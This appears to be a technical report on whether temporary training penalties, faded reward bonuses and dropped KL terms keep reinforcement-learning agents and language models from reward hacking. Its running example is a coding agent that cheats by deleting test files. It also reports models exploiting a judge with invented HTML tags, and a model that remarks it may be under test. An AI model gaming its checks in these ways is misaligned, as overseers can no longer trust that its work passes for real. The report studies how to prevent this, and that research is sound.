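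In the running example, cheating earns 0.2 more than honest work, so the formula multiplies the reference model's odds of cheating by exp(0.2/β). The table shows the resulting cheating rates for two reference models. (These and the other calculations for the coding agent are illustrations, not published results.)

| KL weight β | Reference cheats 1% of the time | Reference cheats once in a million attempts |
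|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
| 0.05 | 35.5% | 0.005% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 99.8% |

If the reference model cheats 1 percent of the time, a policy that always cheats has a KL divergence from it of ln(100), or about 4.6. With a penalty weight β of 0.05, the penalty is 0.23, slightly more than the 0.2 that cheating gains. At a β of 0.02, the penalty is only 0.09. Using a reference model that cheats 10,000 times less often lowers the β at which cheating reaches 50 percent only from about 0.043 to about 0.014.

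Many weights in current use are even lower. Kakkar and colleagues used a fading schedule for their database agent that starts at only 0.005. If the coding agent trained at that weight, its reference model would have to cheat less than once in 10^17 attempts for the best policy to stay mostly honest. The schedule may preserve exploration as intended, but fading such a small penalty would remove little protection against a cheat worth 0.2.

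Because exp(0.2/β) is above 1 for every β, the best policy always cheats more than the reference does. A KL penalty can limit the rise in cheating but, unlike a penalty on cheating itself, it can't push cheating below its starting rate. It therefore can't make cheating disappear from the training samples unless cheating was already rare enough to be absent from them.

In the plain-gradient model used earlier, an agent that starts out cheating 1 percent of the time reaches 50 percent after about 490 updates if there is no penalty. With β at 0.1, it reaches only 6.5 percent after 1,000 updates. If the designer then removes the penalty, cheating climbs to 50 percent in about 100 more updates. The penalty delays the misbehavior by about 600 updates, but by the time it is removed, the agent already cheats more often than it did at the start. The delay could become a fix only if something else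 changed during it, such as the agent getting better at honest work.

### How reference resets loosen the penalty

Resetting the reference policy can also loosen a KL penalty without changing β. Each reset returns the measured distance to zero, so the policy can move the same distance again.

Johannes Ackermann, Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the effect of repeatedly resetting the reference to the newly trained model. The first round of training multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the KL weight. The second round starts from that result and applies the same factor again, for a total of exp(2r/β). After k rounds the factor is exp(kr/β), exactly what a single round with the original reference and a weight of β/k would produce.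 Repeated resets therefore anneal the KL penalty even though β stays fixed.

If β stays at 0.1 and the original reference cheats 1 percent of the time, the coding agent's optimum changes as follows:

| Training round | Equivalent weight without resets | Cheating rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 35.5% |
| 3 | 0.033 | 80.3% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 96.8% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 99.6% |

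The calculation assumes that each round runs until it reaches its optimum. Shorter rounds would loosen the penalty more slowly.

Developers have used resets in large training runs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason, setting the KL weight to 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

*ARMOR* (2026), which tests KL penalties whose reference is the best model so far, identifies a related weakness. The usual form of the penalty penalizes a policy for giving responses that the reference rarely gives, but not for dropping responses that the reference often gives. A policy can therefore narrow its behavior to a few shortcuts with little penalty, provided the reference already uses them. In the coding example, a policy that always cheats is at a distance of 4.6 from the original reference, but only 2.7 from the reference after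 the first reset and 1.0 after the second.

### The penalty as early stopping

The formula describes the end of training, but a run may stop well before that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on what happens along the way. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao et al. used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences between pairs of responses, then trained the policy on a proxy's scores. They could then track the true reward, as defined by the gold model, throughout the policy's training.

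As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL distance, the gold score roughly followed

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on such things as the size of the proxy model.

They then repeated the training with different KL weights, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Changing the weight did not change the gold score at a given KL distance. A larger weight only made the run settle earlier on the same curve, so they compared its effect to early stopping. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

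This result supports the postponement view. If the penalty only determines how far along the curve the policy goes, loosening it lets the policy continue past the peak, and the earlier penalty has no lasting benefit. But Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Their training algorithm also limited how far the policy could move from its own recent versions. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

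KL penalties also did little to prevent hacking in more recent experiments. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training Llama-3.1-8B on the scores of a 14-billion-parameter judge model with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a much larger judge, was similar at every weight. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models looked for loopholes in simulated rule systems, and KL penalties changed their behavior only marginally.

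### How much distance the data can support

If the penalty mainly sets a distance, the designer needs to know how much distance is safe. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate this to the amount of data behind the reward model. They prove that in a simplified setting the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL distance allowed, M is the number of preference comparisons, p is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further cannot raise this ceiling, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to pick out better responses.

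The safe distance grows slowly with the amount of data. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the logarithm from about 7.1 to 13.3. Five hundred times as much data therefore justifies less than twice the distance and raises the maximum gain by about 37 percent. A designer has a reason to loosen the penalty when new preference data arrives, but not merely because training has run longer.

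Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, trained on noiseless preferences, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best true reward and log M explained 99.0 percent, so the test hardly distinguishes the two. Both fit far better than growth proportional to M or its square root. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and left tests with actual policy training to future work.

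A designer can keep the policy near a chosen KL distance by adjusting β automatically. According to Lambert, the first paper to train language models on human preferences did this. Its controller changed β by up to 2 percent per update, raising it when the distance was above a target and lowering it when below. The controller resembles the constraint multipliers described earlier, except that it responds to distance instead of violations.

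That difference matters for the coding agent, which needs a distance of only 4.6 to cheat every time. A designer who set the limit at 13.3 because the reward model was trained on 300,000 comparisons would still allow the agent to do so. Gao and colleagues likewise note that a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

### Fixed weights, schedules and resets compared

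If only the optimum mattered, a schedule that loosens the KL penalty and a series of resets would give the same results. Ackermann and colleagues compared the two on summarizing Reddit posts. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a gold reward model supplied the training preferences and judged the summaries. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary.

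| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed KL penalty | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models substantially and made almost no difference to the fourth. With resets, the smallest Pythia model also beat the larger one trained with a fixed penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the KL weight separately for each method, so a poorly chosen fixed weight probably doesn't explain the gains.

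The explicit β/k schedule keeps the original reference model and has the same optimum in each round as resets do. With Pythia 1B, it gave a notably better result than a fixed weight, but a worse one than resets.

Loosening the penalty raised the true reward above what a fixed weight achieved and didn't cause a collapse, which counts against a simple version of the postponement view. But the test was mild. The weight fell gradually over 1,500 training steps and never reached zero, and summary quality varies by degrees, unlike a yes-or-no behavior such as a coding agent deleting a test.

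According to Ackermann and colleagues, resets work better than a schedule because the penalty after a reset keeps the policy near the region that the previous round found, where the reward model was fairly accurate. A schedule weakens a penalty on distance from the original model, so the policy may drift from that good region into a worse one that is just as far from the original model.

Another comparison supports the idea that the path matters. After five rounds, a run with a weight of 0.3 and resets every 200 steps should have about the same optimum as a run with a fixed weight of 0.06. Their proxy reward model scores were similar at around that point, as the formula predicted, but the run with resets scored significantly higher on the gold model, which the formula could not predict.

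### Flat regions and accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues suspect that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy reward. For example, a judge model may give a wrong answer a high score because of odd formatting, but give a slightly different version of the same answer a low one. The true reward should change little between two such similar responses, so a steep difference in the proxy is probably an error. If small changes to the policy hardly affect its reward, the policy is in a flat region and is less likely to depend on such errors.

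To measure flatness, they made 32 small random changes to the network's weights and recorded the largest resulting drop in reward. They also compared the reward model's preferences with the gold model's on the policy's responses. At the start of each round, the reward rose sharply, as did the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the reward pushes on the network's weights. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient norm fell, the policy moved into a flatter region, and the reward model became more accurate on its responses. The next round started from there. Longer rounds should therefore help, and the benefit did increase with more steps per round, though this took more compute.

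Ackermann and colleagues then replaced the KL penalty with a direct penalty on the size of the gradient, a method called gradient regularization. The program computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly in that direction, and computes the gradient again. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the update so that training favors flatter regions.

The experiments tested the method on grade-school math problems with two kinds of reward. One was a rule that checked the answer, and the other was a score from 1 to 5 given by a small language model that was given the correct answer. Both included bonuses for proper formatting. The table gives accuracy on test problems after training.

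| Training method | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the judge supplied the reward and there was no regularization, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent. Models learned to exploit the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. With a KL penalty, the larger model's accuracy rose to 55.5 percent instead. Removing the KL penalty did no harm under the rule-based reward, and it helped the smaller model.

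The collapse is consistent with the early-stopping account. In the unregularized judge run that Ackermann and colleagues plot, accuracy peaked early and then fell, so stopping at the peak might have avoided most of the damage.

A separate experiment is harder to reconcile with that account. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to follow general instructions and stopped each run early according to its win rate during training. If a KL penalty did nothing that early stopping couldn't do, the runs without a penalty should have caught up, but they still scored lower. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 44.2 percent without regularization, 52.8 percent with a KL penalty, 49.2 percent with resets and 59.2 percent with gradient regularization. The KL penalty also beat no regularization in the two smaller models. Part of its advantage may come from tuning, since the unregularized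 runs had no penalty weight to tune. Resets did not clearly improve on a fixed penalty here, so their success in summarization may not carry over to other tasks.

The flatness argument has gaps that its proponents acknowledge. The proofs assume continuous actions, but a language model outputs discrete tokens. A flat region of the proxy reward can also be wrong. For the coding agent, deleting a test file plausibly works however the agent phrases the command or explains itself, so cheating could be a broad, flat region with full reward. Gradient regularization might then do nothing to discourage cheating, or even favor it.

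### Strict training first, looser training later

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping a model very close to its reference at first makes later training less safe. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B in two phases. The first phase was offline and used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. DPO has its own β, and a larger value keeps the model closer to the reference. In the second phase, which was online, the model generated answers to math problems and was trained on the average score of three small reward models.

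They measured damage as the gap between the proxy reward and true accuracy, each divided by its starting value. The positive gaps over the online phase summed to 31.1 for the lowest β (0.310), 43.0 for the middle one (1.000) and 145.8 for the highest (2.379). They conclude that stricter offline training leads to more reward hacking later.

The design doesn't support that conclusion well. The same β sets the strength of the KL penalty in the online phase, so the strictest model in the first phase was trained with a different penalty in the second. The experiment can't show which phase's penalty caused the difference. Sahoo and colleagues report only three settings and no repeat runs. Three values can fall in six possible orders, so an increasing order would occur by chance one time in six, yet the paper gives a p-value below 0.05.

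The damage measure is also fragile. In the run with the lowest β, the gap swung as low as −3 million, probably because the first batch had no correct answers. The formula divides by the starting value plus about 0.0000001, so with a starting value of zero, an accuracy of 36 percent later in training would appear as about 3 million. Since the gap is the proxy minus the true reward, the swing may mean that the model got better at math. The damage total ignores negative gaps, and Sahoo and colleagues report no raw accuracies that would settle the question.

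The paper's explanation is that strict offline training makes the model's responses less varied, which makes the reward models disagree more about them, and online training then exploits the disagreement. The reward models did disagree more at higher β. But the three models' outputs were almost equally random after the offline phase, at about 0.81 to 0.82, and the strictest model's outputs became slightly more random during online training. The proof in the appendix concludes that randomness rises with β, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support. The paper's conclusion also states that strict training pushes responses away from the reward model's training data, but the measured responses were slightly closer to it.

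The possibility is still worth testing, because a narrow starting policy could leave an agent with fewer honest ways to improve. A better experiment would vary the offline β, keep the online penalty the same, repeat each run several times and report plain accuracy.

### Why many developers have dropped the penalty

KL penalties became standard when language models were trained mostly with learned reward models. Many developers now omit them for tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert explains that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. *DAPO* (2025), an influential recipe for training models to solve problems through long written reasoning, gives a different reason for omitting the KL term. It considers the restriction unnecessary because such a model can move far from its starting point during training. *DAPO* reports the gain from adding each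 of its other components in turn, but no such test for removing the KL term.

Other groups did test the effect of the KL penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's model, describes an experiment by the Skywork-OR1 team in which the KL term pulled the policy toward the reference model until the distance between them was almost zero. Scores on a mathematics competition then stopped improving. Skywork-OR1 and several other projects in the survey omitted the term, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and still reported substantial gains. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a fairly strong KL weight of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training on math problems but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method.

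The case for dropping the penalty is weaker when a program can check only part of the task. *GUI-Libra* (2026) uses such partial checks as rewards to train models to operate graphical interfaces. Without a KL penalty, the models' training reward kept rising while their performance in evaluations fell. A KL weight of 0.005 for the larger models and 0.001 for the smaller ones made performance more consistent. In the coding example, such weights would be far too small to change the best policy, so they may have helped by slowing or steadying training.

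Tool-using agents may take dozens of turns on a task, and the program that generates their attempts often runs a slightly different or older version of the network than the one being trained. Lambert reports that this mismatch, rather than distance from the original model, has become the main cause of failed training runs. The newer recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, use no KL penalty. Lambert and his coauthors found that a small penalty made collapses less severe in their terminal agent but lowered its reward, so they set β to zero.

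Instead of using the penalty, they ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the network that generated the attempt and the network being trained. This helps keep individual updates reliable, but like resetting the reference at every step, it involves no comparison with the original model. The coding agent could still gradually go from cheating 1 percent of the time to 99 percent.

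Developers who rely on checkable rewards therefore depend heavily on the quality of the checks. In *Tmax*, the paper on that terminal agent, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to audit the training tasks they had generated. The model flagged 76.4 percent as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and 10.9 percent as giving away the answer in the agent's starting files. They had a model repair the faulty tasks before training, which directly reduces the incentive to cheat, whereas a small KL penalty would have left that incentive in place.

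## Do game and robot agents keep what a withdrawn bonus or constraint taught them?

Engineers have for years trained game-playing agents and simulated robots with temporary bonuses or constraints, and some measured what the agents did after these were withdrawn. Their results suggest that agents tend to keep a skill that the final reward also reinforces, but that nothing maintains restraint that the final reward doesn't reinforce. The evidence about skills is stronger, mainly because few of these experiments measured restraint.

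### A danger zone enforced only in training

*Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) tested restraint directly, using an agent trained to travel between random points in a square 2 units wide. At each of 50 steps, the agent could stay put or move 0.05 units up, down, left or right. The square had a circular danger zone with a radius of 0.4 in the middle, and the zone had a more hazardous core with a radius of 0.2. Starts and goals were always outside the zone, but many routes between them led through it. During testing, nothing stopped the agent from crossing it.

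This agent has no reward function. Its network estimates the probability that each action will lead to the goal, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The program learns from every attempt in two ways. It treats places the agent reached as if they had been the goal, and moves the estimates for the actions that led there toward 1. It also moves the estimates for the original goal toward a number that reflects how close the agent came.

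Zhang and colleagues built the constraint into these targets using a method they call clamping. If an action would take the agent into the zone, the program set that action's target to 0 in both cases. The network therefore learns to predict that entering the zone never leads to the goal, which is false but works as a prohibition.

They also tried two interventions on the agent's actions. "Re-select" replaced an unsafe action with the safe one that the network rated highest, and "stay" canceled the unsafe action and left the agent where it was. They trained agents with clamping alone, each intervention alone, and each intervention plus clamping. They then switched off clamping and the interventions and recorded 5,000 test trips for each setting. Almost all versions reached their goals accurately and avoided the core.

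The five comparison methods did less well:

- Two methods that learn only from relabeled successes avoided the core better after training with "re-select", but they ended farther from their goals and did worse with "stay".
- Two reinforcement learning methods, DQN and A2C, could receive the constraint only as a penalty in the reward. They either approached the goal while still entering the hazard, or avoided the core only because they stayed far from the goal.
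- A contrastive method, which learns by comparing states from different trips, managed neither reliably.

The DQN and A2C agents are the closest match to an annealed penalty, but their failure doesn't show that reward penalties wear off faster than clamped targets. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues put a solid obstacle of the same size in the same place. On average, DQN ended 0.30 units from the goal, compared with 0.07 with no obstacle, and their own method ended 0.15 units away, compared with 0.09. DQN's reward depended on straight-line distance, so DQN had trouble with detours even when it could not pass through the obstacle.

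The successful agents also had little to gain by crossing the zone, because the test measured final distance, not speed. By a rough calculation, a trip from 0.6 units left of the center to 0.6 units right of it takes 24 moves straight through and 40 around the zone, both within the limit of 50. Many diagonal trips take the same number of moves through the zone or around it, because the agent can't move diagonally.

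Training also ended when the constraint was removed, so the agents were tested with a network that was no longer learning. The result shows that they had learned the rule and did not depend on the interventions, but not that they would keep following it after more training. Without clamping, each successful crossing would push the network's estimates back toward 1. A harder test would continue training without the constraint, add a small reward for every step saved, and track how often the agents cross.

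### Hazards that agents forget

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) shows how continued training can erase caution. It studies deep Q-networks (the DQNs above), which replace the table of Q-values with a neural network. In a game called Adventure Seeker, the agent moves left or right on a hill and earns more the higher it stands. If it goes too far, it falls off and the game ends.

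An agent that falls gets no further reward, so the task itself rewards caution. The DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training it went back to always moving right.

Lipton and colleagues attribute the problem to the agent's success. A DQN usually trains on a store of recent experiences, so once the agent stops falling, its old falls drop out of the store. The network learns from the remaining experiences that higher is always better, right up to the edge. A larger penalty for falling doesn't help, because the penalized experiences disappear too. Even if the program kept every experience, falls would eventually become a negligible share of the training data.

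This result counts against the first half of the pattern, since the agent lost caution that the reward encouraged. It also complicates the case for a lasting fix. An agent that no longer encounters a hazard gets no reminder that the hazard is harmful, and its network can drift back toward unsafe behavior by generalizing from safe experience. In Adventure Seeker, the next fall teaches the agent caution again, but a coding agent that drifts back to cheating after its penalty has faded earns a reward of 1.0 and learns to keep cheating.

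Lipton and colleagues' remedy is roughly the reverse of annealing. They train a second network, the fear model, to predict whether a catastrophe is only a few steps away. Half of its training examples are states that came shortly before past catastrophes, and the program never discards these states. The program multiplies the fear model's output by a weight and subtracts the result from the DQN's learning target. The weight rises from zero to its full value early in training and stays there.

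In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying past catastrophes more often, without a fear model, didn't help. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents with fear models scored higher but lost lives about as often as ordinary DQNs. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the game may offer a strong incentive to trade lives for points.

They also prove that a permanent penalty can have little effect on reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time, a fear penalty of weight λ lowers the average reward by at most λε. With a weight of 0.5 and an ε of 1 percent, the loss is at most 0.005. The result is useful only if the best policy rarely goes near danger. The coding agent's highest-scoring policy cheats every time, so the guarantee gives little reassurance that a permanent penalty would lower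 its reward only slightly.

### Bonuses for learning to stand

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, used a fading bonus to teach simulated bodies to compete. Their games included sumo wrestling and a penalty shootout, with 1,000 points for winning and −1,000 for losing. An agent that can't yet stand or walk almost never wins by chance, so they added an exploration reward at every step for basics such as staying upright and moving toward the goal. The combined reward was

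α × exploration reward + (1 − α) × competition reward

where α fell linearly to zero over the first 500 training iterations, or 1,000 for the shootout. The exploration reward was typically present for only 10 to 15 percent of training.

For comparison, they trained other agents on the sum of the two rewards throughout, then had the two groups play each other over 800 games at various points in training. The agents whose bonus had faded won by a clear margin. With a permanent bonus, sumo wrestlers just stood and moved toward the center of the ring. Goalkeepers learned to stay upright but not to defend, and kickers carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it.

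The wrestlers trained with the fading bonus could still stand after it was gone. Bansal and colleagues put one alone in a simulated wind, which it had never experienced, and compared it with an agent trained only to walk. At the weakest force tested, the wrestler lasted 372 steps on average and the walker 179. At the strongest, the wrestler lasted 123 and the walker 95.

This supports the first half of the pattern, because a wrestler who falls loses the match. The same experiment could have tested the second half, because the exploration reward also included small penalties for effort and hard impacts, which faded along with the bonus for standing. Agents can win without avoiding hard impacts, and one humanoid wrestler learned to knock its opponent over with its head. But the comparison counted wins, so it doesn't show whether the agents hit harder once the penalty was gone.

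### A teacher that fades out

In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a large "student" network on 30 three-dimensional tasks, including mazes and laser tag. They penalized the student when its action probabilities differed from those of a smaller, previously trained teacher, and they varied the schedule for the penalty's weight. The table shows the student's scores after 1 billion and 10 billion frames of experience, where 100 means human-level performance on every task. The second column, calculated for this report, is the penalty's average weight multiplied by the number of frames, in billions, for which it applied.

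| Weight on imitating the teacher | Total weight | Score at 1 billion | Score at 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 0.5 | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 1 | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 1 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion | 2 | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 4 | 39.2 | 50.3 |
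| Constant at 1 | 10 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 20 | 39.6 | 40.8 |

The teacher's final score was 39.7. Students trained with a constant weight stayed close to that score, while those trained with a fading weight scored well above it. Eight billion frames after the weight reached zero, the best of these still led an untaught student by about 9 points.

Schedules with the same total weight also finished within 2 points of each other, even when one lasted twice as long, which fits the two-option model of the coding agent. But this evidence comes from only a handful of runs, and Bahrpeyma still lists as unresolved how the speed at which a shaping signal changes is related to how stably the agent learns.

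The students kept what the tasks rewarded. One navigation task sends the agent back to a random place in a maze after each success, and only an agent that remembers the layout can score above 300. A student trained without a teacher never learned to remember it. Students with specialist teachers did, because they had to remember the maze to predict what their teachers would do next.

The students' ability to outgrow their teacher should concern a safety designer. The imitation term held them near the teacher's level only while it had weight, and afterward they abandoned whatever parts of the teacher's behavior were lowering their scores. If the teacher had been cautious in ways that lowered the score, the students would probably have abandoned that caution too. Schmitt and colleagues measured scores, not particular habits, so their results don't test this directly.

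### Letting the task reward choose the weight

A designer can also let the training program set the schedule. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) multiply a shaping reward by a weight that can differ for each state and action. The program trains the policy on the task reward plus the weighted shaping reward, adjusts the weights in whatever direction raises the task reward alone, and repeats. Unlike a constraint multiplier, these weights rise only when the shaping reward improves the task reward.

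On the cart-pole task, Hu and colleagues first gave a bonus for pushing in the direction that helps keep the pole upright. Two versions of their method raised the bonus's average weight from 1, one to 1.5 and the other to 1.8. When they instead penalized the helpful pushes, the weights became negative, which turned the penalty into a bonus.

They then tried five simulated robots with a shaping reward that safety research had used as a constraint. It favored an average torque (the turning force at each joint) below 0.25. For a one-legged hopping robot, two versions of the method first reduced torque and then increased it. Both versions earned far more task reward than an agent that kept the shaping reward at full weight. Torque also rose for a two-legged walking robot.

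The hopper is the clearest case here of restraint appearing and then disappearing during continued training. As with PIES, the method treats any advice that lowers the task reward as bad. Hu and colleagues state that they cared only about the task reward in this test, so the method did what they wanted. The result is imperfect evidence about what happens when a penalty is simply withdrawn, because a negative weight turns the penalty for high torque into a bonus. The robot may have been responding to that bonus as well as to the loss of the penalty.

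### Skills lost before they paid

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a network to imitate about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft gameplay. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes, rewarding it for each item along the way. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the pretrained network.

The penalty protected skills that the agent would need later. To make a pickaxe, a player must first collect logs, cut planks and build a crafting table. While the agent is still learning to collect logs, it gets no reward for knowing how to make a pickaxe, and updates that make it better at collecting logs can make it worse at making pickaxes.

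In the best version, Baker and colleagues first trained the network further on videos of the opening minutes of the game. With the KL penalty, this agent reached a reward of about 25, made iron pickaxes in more than 80 percent of episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Without the penalty, the agent learned to make only the first few items, and its progress stalled after 100,000 episodes. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to forgetting. An agent that started from a random network earned almost no reward.

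Later researchers made such a penalty temporary. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) starts from one of Baker and colleagues' networks with a KL weight of 0.1 and multiplies the weight by 0.999 after each iteration, so it halves about every 690 iterations. The penalty is meant to prevent forgetting early in training, and it fades so that the agent can eventually reach the best policy. This makes sense if the task reward starts reinforcing the protected skills before the penalty becomes weak. If the task never rewards a safety habit, no reward would take over as the penalty fades.

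Even the diamond-seeking agent seems to have lost some ability that its reward didn't encourage. *GROOT* (2023) compares several Minecraft agents and reports that the version from before reinforcement learning did better on exploration tasks. It attributes this to the varied play in that version's training videos of the game's opening minutes. The diamond-seeking agent started from that version, so reinforcement learning apparently weakened what it had learned from the videos.

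These results fit both halves of the pattern, but the run without a KL penalty also supports the case for a lasting fix. That agent would have earned more reward by making a pickaxe, but it did not relearn the skill after losing it. Similarly, the agent that started from the original pretrained network learned to make furnaces but not to smelt iron, probably because it almost never tried smelting even when it had the materials.

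Whether cheating would also stay lost depends on how hard the cheat is to find by accident. In Minecraft, collecting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, and Baker and colleagues estimate that a random policy has a one in 2^60 chance of doing this, or about one in a billion billion. A coding agent can delete a test file with one short command, so it would probably find that cheat by accident much more easily.

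## Does safety training survive later training without it?

Developers usually train language models in stages, each with its own data and measure of success. They first pretrain the model on large amounts of text, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to imitate example responses. The next stage is often direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Many pipelines finish with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer. If an early stage teaches a safe habit and a later one doesn't reward it, the safety training has in effect been faded out in one abrupt step.

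In several studies, a later stage of training changed a model's traits a great deal, sometimes for the worse, but none of these studies cleanly tests an annealed penalty. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that penalizes a serious kind of misbehavior in a language model, withdraws the penalty, and keeps training on the remaining reward long enough to see whether the misbehavior returns.

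### When a suppressed trait should grow back

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common. The team checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They want developers to find and correct the training pressures that cause misaligned traits, as do people who think a fading penalty only postpones misbehavior. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion from its toy model.

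A simpler formula is easier to apply to a fade. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows it from population genetics and applies it to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that samples a group of attempts at each task. An attempt's normalized advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a behavior appears in a share p of attempts, with an average normalized advantage of Ā, each batch changes its log-weight by

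Δθ = κη × p × Ā

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. The Beam team fitted this constant to one run and used it to predict how much various parts of the reward would rise after SFT. Other developers had reported that most safety-relevant behaviors are already in place by the end of SFT. The Beam team agreed that the SFT model is informative, but found that reinforcement learning can change how common these behaviors are dramatically. Starting share and advantage together predicted the changes better.

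Under the formula, the coding agent's cheating starts to recover at the same threshold as before, a penalty weight of 0.2, but the speed of recovery depends on how much cheating is left. The table shows how long cheating takes to climb back to 5 percent if each honest attempt has an 80 percent chance of passing and κη is 1. The calculations for the coding agent are again illustrations, not published results. The last column uses the ordinary replicator equation of population genetics, in which log-weight changes with the advantage alone.

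| Cheating rate when the penalty ends | Updates to reach 5%, Beam formula | Updates to reach 5%, ordinary replicator |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 165 | about 3 |
| 0.1% | about 2,000 | about 8 |
| 0.01% | about 20,000 | about 13 |
| One in a million | about 2 million | about 22 |

Making cheating ten times rarer makes the delay roughly ten times longer under the Beam formula, but adds only about five updates under the ordinary equation. So if a penalty lasts, it is mostly because of the extra factor of p in the Beam formula. Both columns use exact averages, so neither accounts for runs that never sample a cheat. The Beam report makes the related point that reward stops rising at the level the model could reach by taking the best of a limited number of attempts.

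In the earlier two-option model, halving the incentive to cheat doubled the delay before the agent relearned cheating, so an agent that got better at honest work also relearned cheating more slowly. GRPO's normalization partly undoes this slowdown because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which also shrinks as honest work improves.

| Honest success rate | Underlying incentive | Normalized advantage of a rare cheat |
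|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The incentive to cheat falls by a factor of twenty from the top row to the bottom, but the strength with which training reinforces each instance of cheating falls only by a factor of five. A designer who relies on the agent's growing skill to prevent cheating should check whether the training method rescales rewards in this way.

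### A trait that fell and rose again

Olmo 3 is a family of open language models whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from every stage of training, so researchers can see when a trait appears and disappears. The study *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* searched responses to five safety benchmarks for remarks by the model that it may be taking a test. Researchers at Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute had found that such remarks inflate measured safety.

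The remarks were rare during pretraining, at about 1 percent. They became much more common in SFT, fell sharply in DPO, and rose again in RLVR. Two releases of the 32-billion-parameter model were trained identically except that the newer one had about three more weeks of RLVR, and one made such remarks about twice as often as the other.

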